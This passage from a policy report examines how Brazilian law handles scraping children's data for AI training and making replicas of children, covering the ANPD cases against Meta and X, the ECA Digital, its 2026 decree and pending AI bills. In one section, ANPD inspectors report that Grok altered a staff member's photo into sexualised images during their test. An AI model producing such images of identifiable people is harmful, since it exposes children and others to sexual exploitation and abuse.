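Outsiders can't easily check compliance. The August decision gives no details of how Meta will keep minors' data out. Excluding minors' accounts is relatively easy if they gave their true age, but some children lie. Finding children in adults' photos would require imperfect filtering software, as would a general scraping ban. Meta promised to give the ANPD evidence of its security measures and internal controls, which is better than an assurance alone. However, under the ANPD's 2025 technical note, outside groups that join an investigation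 can see only the public documents and can normally make only one submission. Idec and Alana Institute had both asked to join the Meta case.

### Where the cases stand

Neither case seems to have reached a final decision by December 2026. The Meta investigation was still open in 2025, when the ANPD wrote those rules for outside groups. The X investigation was still open in January 2026, when inspectors at the ANPD (2026) proposed a separate one into sexual deepfakes made with Grok.

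The inspectors' January note describes part of X's defence in the training case. X told the ANPD that it had taken measures against memorisation and against attacks that try to reconstruct training data from a model, and that its safety team considered the general security risks minimal. The inspectors thought X might be underestimating the risks. They also observed that the measures X had described covered only text, because Grok could not yet produce video or audio when the ANPD asked for the information. Their doubts are a reason to be cautious about X's assessment, but the inspectors were discussing deepfakes and did not say that X had broken the December 2024 order.

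The ANPD has decided that Meta had not justified training on children's data. But without final decisions, it has also not settled the main legal question of whether a company with a better balancing test could justify it. If one could, the ANPD might eventually allow the training that Human Rights Watch wants Brazil to prohibit.

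## Has Brazil written the two bans into law?

Brazil has not written either ban into law so far. Since Han's report, it has passed the ECA Digital, a law on children's safety online, and adopted the national policy for which Human Rights Watch first proposed the bans. Neither one bans scraping children's data into AI systems or making digital replicas of children without consent, and neither does the AI bill that the Senate passed in December 2024. Brazil does have a law against sexual fakes of children, but it is older than AI image generators.

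### The ECA Digital's rule on children's data

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva signed the ECA Digital (Law 15.211) on 17 September 2025. In Human Rights Watch's *Brazil Passes Landmark Law to Protect Children Online* (2025), Han said that children were "finally getting the protections they need and deserve". Human Rights Watch linked her 2024 findings to one clause, which bars online services from processing children's data if doing so would "cause, facilitate, or contribute to" a breach of their privacy or other legal rights.

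The clause is paragraph 2 of Article 7 in Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei nº 15.211, de 17 de setembro de 2025* (2025). It covers everyone under 18 and makes no exception for parental consent. It also protects children's data no matter who holds the account, whereas the ANPD's restriction on Meta may cover only minors' own accounts.

But the clause prohibits scraping or AI training only if the ANPD can show that the processing contributed to a violation of children's rights. That is fairly easy if a model reproduces a child's photo and name, and much harder if the photo was one of billions and the model never reproduces it. A company could also argue that it had a legitimate interest, had done a proper balancing test and so had violated nobody's rights. This would revive the disagreement about Article 14 of the LGPD under a new law.

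Congress could have been more definite about AI training, as it was about other uses of data in the same law. Article 13 lets companies use data collected for age checks only for that purpose, which rules out training AI on it. Article 26 forbids building behavioural profiles of children for advertising. The law has no equivalent sentence about training data.

The duty to write impact reports may matter more in practice. Under Article 16, a company that processes children's data, especially for purposes its service does not strictly need, must map the risks, try to reduce them and produce a report that the ANPD can demand. Training an image generator on family posts seems to be such a purpose. The implementing decree, Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 12.880, de 18 de março de 2026* (2026), also requires companies to publish a plain-language summary of their assessment of risks to children's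 safety and health. These summaries would give outsiders something to check, which they largely lack in the Meta and X cases.

Fines under the law can reach 10 percent of a corporate group's revenue in Brazil, a much more serious threat than the daily fine of 50,000 reais that Meta faced in 2024. Only a court can suspend or ban a service. The law took effect on 17 March 2026, the date set by Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei nº 15.352, de 25 de fevereiro de 2026* (2026). Human Rights Watch warned that enforcement would determine whether the law meaningfully protected children.

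### Would it reach LAION?

Brazil has probably not written the two bans into law. The ECA Digital does apply to digital products and services that are aimed at children in Brazil or that children are likely to access, wherever the supplier is based, so being in Germany would be no defence.

Article 1 describes likely access in three parts: children would probably use the service and find it attractive, they can get to it easily, and it poses a significant risk to their privacy, safety or development. A file of 5.5 billion links for machine learning researchers does not attract children. A court seems unlikely to accept that any one part is enough, because a test of likely access would then cover services that no child would open. LAION's critics could still argue that one part is enough, since the law calls them "situations", and that a dataset containing children's names is clearly a privacy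 risk.

Fining a dataset builder would also be difficult. For a supplier with no revenue, the law sets the fine at 10 to 1,000 reais per registered user. A nonprofit that publishes files may have no registered users, so its fine could be zero.

One broader duty, in Article 27, requires suppliers of any digital product or service available in Brazil to remove and report apparent child sexual abuse content that they detect. This might apply to dataset builders, but it would not cover ordinary photos of children, such as a birthday photo.

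If a company trains a public image generator on such a dataset and teenagers are likely to use the generator, Article 7 applies to the company's handling of all children's data, including photos of toddlers who have never used it. The ECA Digital can therefore restrain some companies that train on scraped photos, but probably not an organisation that only collects the links. It might not restrain a developer that sells only to businesses either.

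### The national policy arrived without the bans

CONANDA's 90-day deadline for the national policy ran out in early July 2024. It had set up the drafting group only on 12 June, according to slides published by Brazil's internet steering committee (CGI.br, 2024). That December, CONANDA issued general guidelines in *Resolução nº 257, de 12 de dezembro de 2024* (Diário Oficial da União, 2024). These list unlawful data processing among the abuses the policy should tackle, but mention AI mainly as something to encourage, counting AI models among the "digital public goods" that could benefit children.

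The federal government created the policy in March 2026, about 20 months late, in the same decree that implements the ECA Digital. The chapter on the policy does not mention AI. It lists respect for children's privacy as a principle but relies on the LGPD and the ECA Digital to define it. A permanent committee that includes the ANPD and CONANDA must draw up a three-year plan. The plan could address scraping and replicas, but it could not by itself bind developers.

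Under a separate article of the decree, chatbots and similar generative AI services that children are likely to use must make clear that they are artificial, avoid manipulating children, assess the risks and have safeguards. These rules protect children who talk to chatbots but offer little to children whose photos were used in training.

Data Privacy Brasil's *ECA Digital em prática* (2026) explains that the decree was meant to spell out duties that the law had stated in more general terms. The decree did not do this for the clause that Human Rights Watch praised. It also did not adopt the idea, from CONANDA's *Resolução nº 245, de 5 de abril de 2024* (2024), that children's data should have the same status as sensitive data. A binding rule to this effect would have ruled out legitimate interest, the legal ground Meta relied on.

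### What the AI bill would change

By September 2024, Human Rights Watch wanted the bans included in the AI bill. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the official record, shows that the Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024, with four senators recording votes against, and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies the following March. The Chamber postponed it in June 2026, and it was still stalled in late November.

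The Senate's text gives people affected by AI systems a right to privacy and data protection, but leaves existing law to define that right. This only partly meets Human Rights Watch's general request to Congress in June 2024. The bill would also prohibit AI systems intended for producing child sexual abuse material. This would clearly cover an app built to undress schoolgirls in photos, but it is less clear whether it would cover a general image generator that some people misuse. The bill does not prohibit scraping children's data.

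The bill's main rules on training data, in Articles 62 to 66, are about copyright. According to Culture Ministry slides for a September 2025 hearing, on the Câmara dos Deputados website, developers would have to disclose what content they trained on, and creators could refuse the use of their work or be paid for it. Article 63 exempts data mining by bodies such as research institutions and libraries without commercial aims.

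These rules might help some families by accident. Copyright in a photo normally belongs to whoever took it, so a parent could refuse to let a developer use a birthday photo they took. But the copyright in a class photo would usually belong to the photographer, and the child would have no say. LAION might also try to use the exception in Article 63, although that would only answer a copyright claim, not excuse a breach of the LGPD.

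Article 66 is more relevant because it deals with people's images and voices. It would require AI systems to respect the personality rights of identifiable people, which Brazil's Civil Code already protects. Developers would find it harder to argue that those rights do not apply to AI, but the article falls far short of a ban.

The arguments at the Chamber's hearings were mostly about creators and money. Book publishers, in slides on the Câmara dos Deputados website, wanted Article 63 deleted. They called unlicensed use an enormous risk to Brazil's creative industries and pointed out that AI companies were already approaching publishers for licences, which suggested that paying was feasible. On the other side, a speaker from the Institute of Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro, in slides on the same site, said developers might train abroad without paying while Brazil failed to develop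 competitive models of its own.

Neither argument applies well to children. A publisher can set a price for its books, but paying a family does not make it easier to foresee how people will use a model trained on their child's photo. The worry about training abroad is more serious, since LAION is already outside Brazil. Still, Congress could apply a ban to any company that offers its model in Brazil, wherever it trained the model.

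The Chamber might even remove the copyright section. *Indicação 76/2026* (2026), a paper from the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers (IAB), discusses that possibility. Deleting the whole section would also remove Article 66, the bill's rule on people's images and voices.

Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial* (2026) reports that the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a revised version of a smaller bill, Bill 6706/25, in August. It would amend Brazil's main internet law to say that data protection rules also apply to data used by AI systems. The ANPD had already applied the LGPD to AI training by Meta and X, but the bill would remove any doubt that the rules apply. It would not settle whether those rules allow training on children's photos.

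### Sexual fakes and other replicas

Since 2008, Brazil's child protection statute has made it a crime to simulate a child's participation in an explicit sexual or pornographic scene by altering a photo or video, and to distribute or keep the result. The statute protects everyone under 18, and its wording easily fits an AI-made nude of a classmate. It may not fit a fake of a girl in a bikini or underwear. Courts can impose juvenile measures on classmates under 18 who make the fakes, but cannot convict them of a crime.

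Human Rights Watch cited two bills on sexual deepfakes, 5342/2023 and 5394/2023. The first was still pending in May 2025. Neither is as broad as the replica ban, which would also cover nonsexual fakes.

Law 15.123 of April 2025 covers more than sexual images. It increases the sentence for psychological violence against a woman if the offender used AI or similar technology to alter her image or voice. It might apply to a humiliating fake video of a teenage girl, but not of a boy, and prosecutors would have to prove the psychological violence itself.

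The ANPD's inspectors took a wider view in their January 2026 note on Grok. When they tested the chatbot with photos of one of their staff, it changed his clothes and put him in a sexualised setting. They concluded that making sexualised images of children violates Article 14 of the LGPD because it is plainly against children's best interests. They proposed ordering X to immediately stop Grok from making such images if joint action with other authorities proved impossible.

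Part of their reasoning applies to more than sexual images. They wrote that any synthetic content about an identifiable person is personal data, and that generating it counts as processing. On this view, a company whose tool makes a fake video of a girl insulting her teacher needs a legal ground and must respect her best interests.

The inspectors also held the platform responsible, even though a user types the request. This matters because the LGPD may not apply to the teenager who asks for the fake. But this was an inspectors' opinion in a case about sexual images, and the opinion would regulate other replicas without banning them.

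The March 2026 decree adds two useful restrictions. It treats services that generate sexually explicit images as pornography, so they must verify users' ages and keep minors out. That should make it harder for schoolchildren to use "undressing" apps on each other's photos, though it does not stop adults from using them. The decree also bars platforms from showing or promoting content that exposes children to degrading situations, which could cover cruel fakes that are not sexual.

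In August 2026 the authority began asking 11 social media and messaging companies, including Meta, TikTok, X, Discord and Telegram, what they were doing about illegal content (ANPD, 2026). It is checking whether they comply with the ECA Digital and two decrees of May 2026: Decree 12.975, on platforms' duties, and Decree 12.976, on violence against women online. The ANPD's plan for enforcing the decrees specifically includes intimate images made or altered with AI.

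The authority planned to finish by November. It was using the companies' answers, preferably "yes" or "no" with a short explanation, to decide where to investigate further. This is a sensible start, but companies have an interest in overstating their safeguards, and in January the ANPD's inspectors had already doubted X's assurances about Grok.

### Can a child get redress?

The ECA Digital makes it easier to get harmful posts removed. Under Article 29, a service likely to be used by children must take down content in the law's listed categories, such as sexual abuse, pornography, bullying or harassment, once the victim, a representative, a prosecutor or a children's rights organisation reports it. No court order is needed. The girl in the fake video could probably use this procedure if her classmates were bullying her with it.

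The procedure is a poor fit for the families in Han's findings. A photo of a newborn with her sister is not harmful content in this sense, and taking down the post would not undo any AI training. The law's penalties do not include compensation for the child, so a family that wants it still has to sue.

The table sets the requests against the law in force and the main bills.

| Request | Law in force, December 2026 | Main bills |
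|---|---|---|
| Ban scraping children's data into AI systems | No general ban. The ECA Digital forbids processing that contributes to violating children's rights, but probably does not reach dataset builders. | The AI bill has no such ban. Bill 6706/25 would confirm that data protection rules apply to AI. |
| Ban nonconsensual replicas of children | Sexual fakes are a crime. Other fakes are covered only in some circumstances. | The AI bill would prohibit systems intended for making child abuse material and require respect for personality rights. |
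| Give harmed children justice and remedy | Faster removal of harmful posts, and the existing right to sue. No specific remedy for use in training. | Copyright owners could refuse or seek payment, but this right would not belong to the child as the person pictured. |
| Put privacy protections for everyone, especially children, in the AI rules | Not applicable, since Congress has not passed the AI bill. | The AI bill includes a general right to privacy and data protection, based on existing law. |
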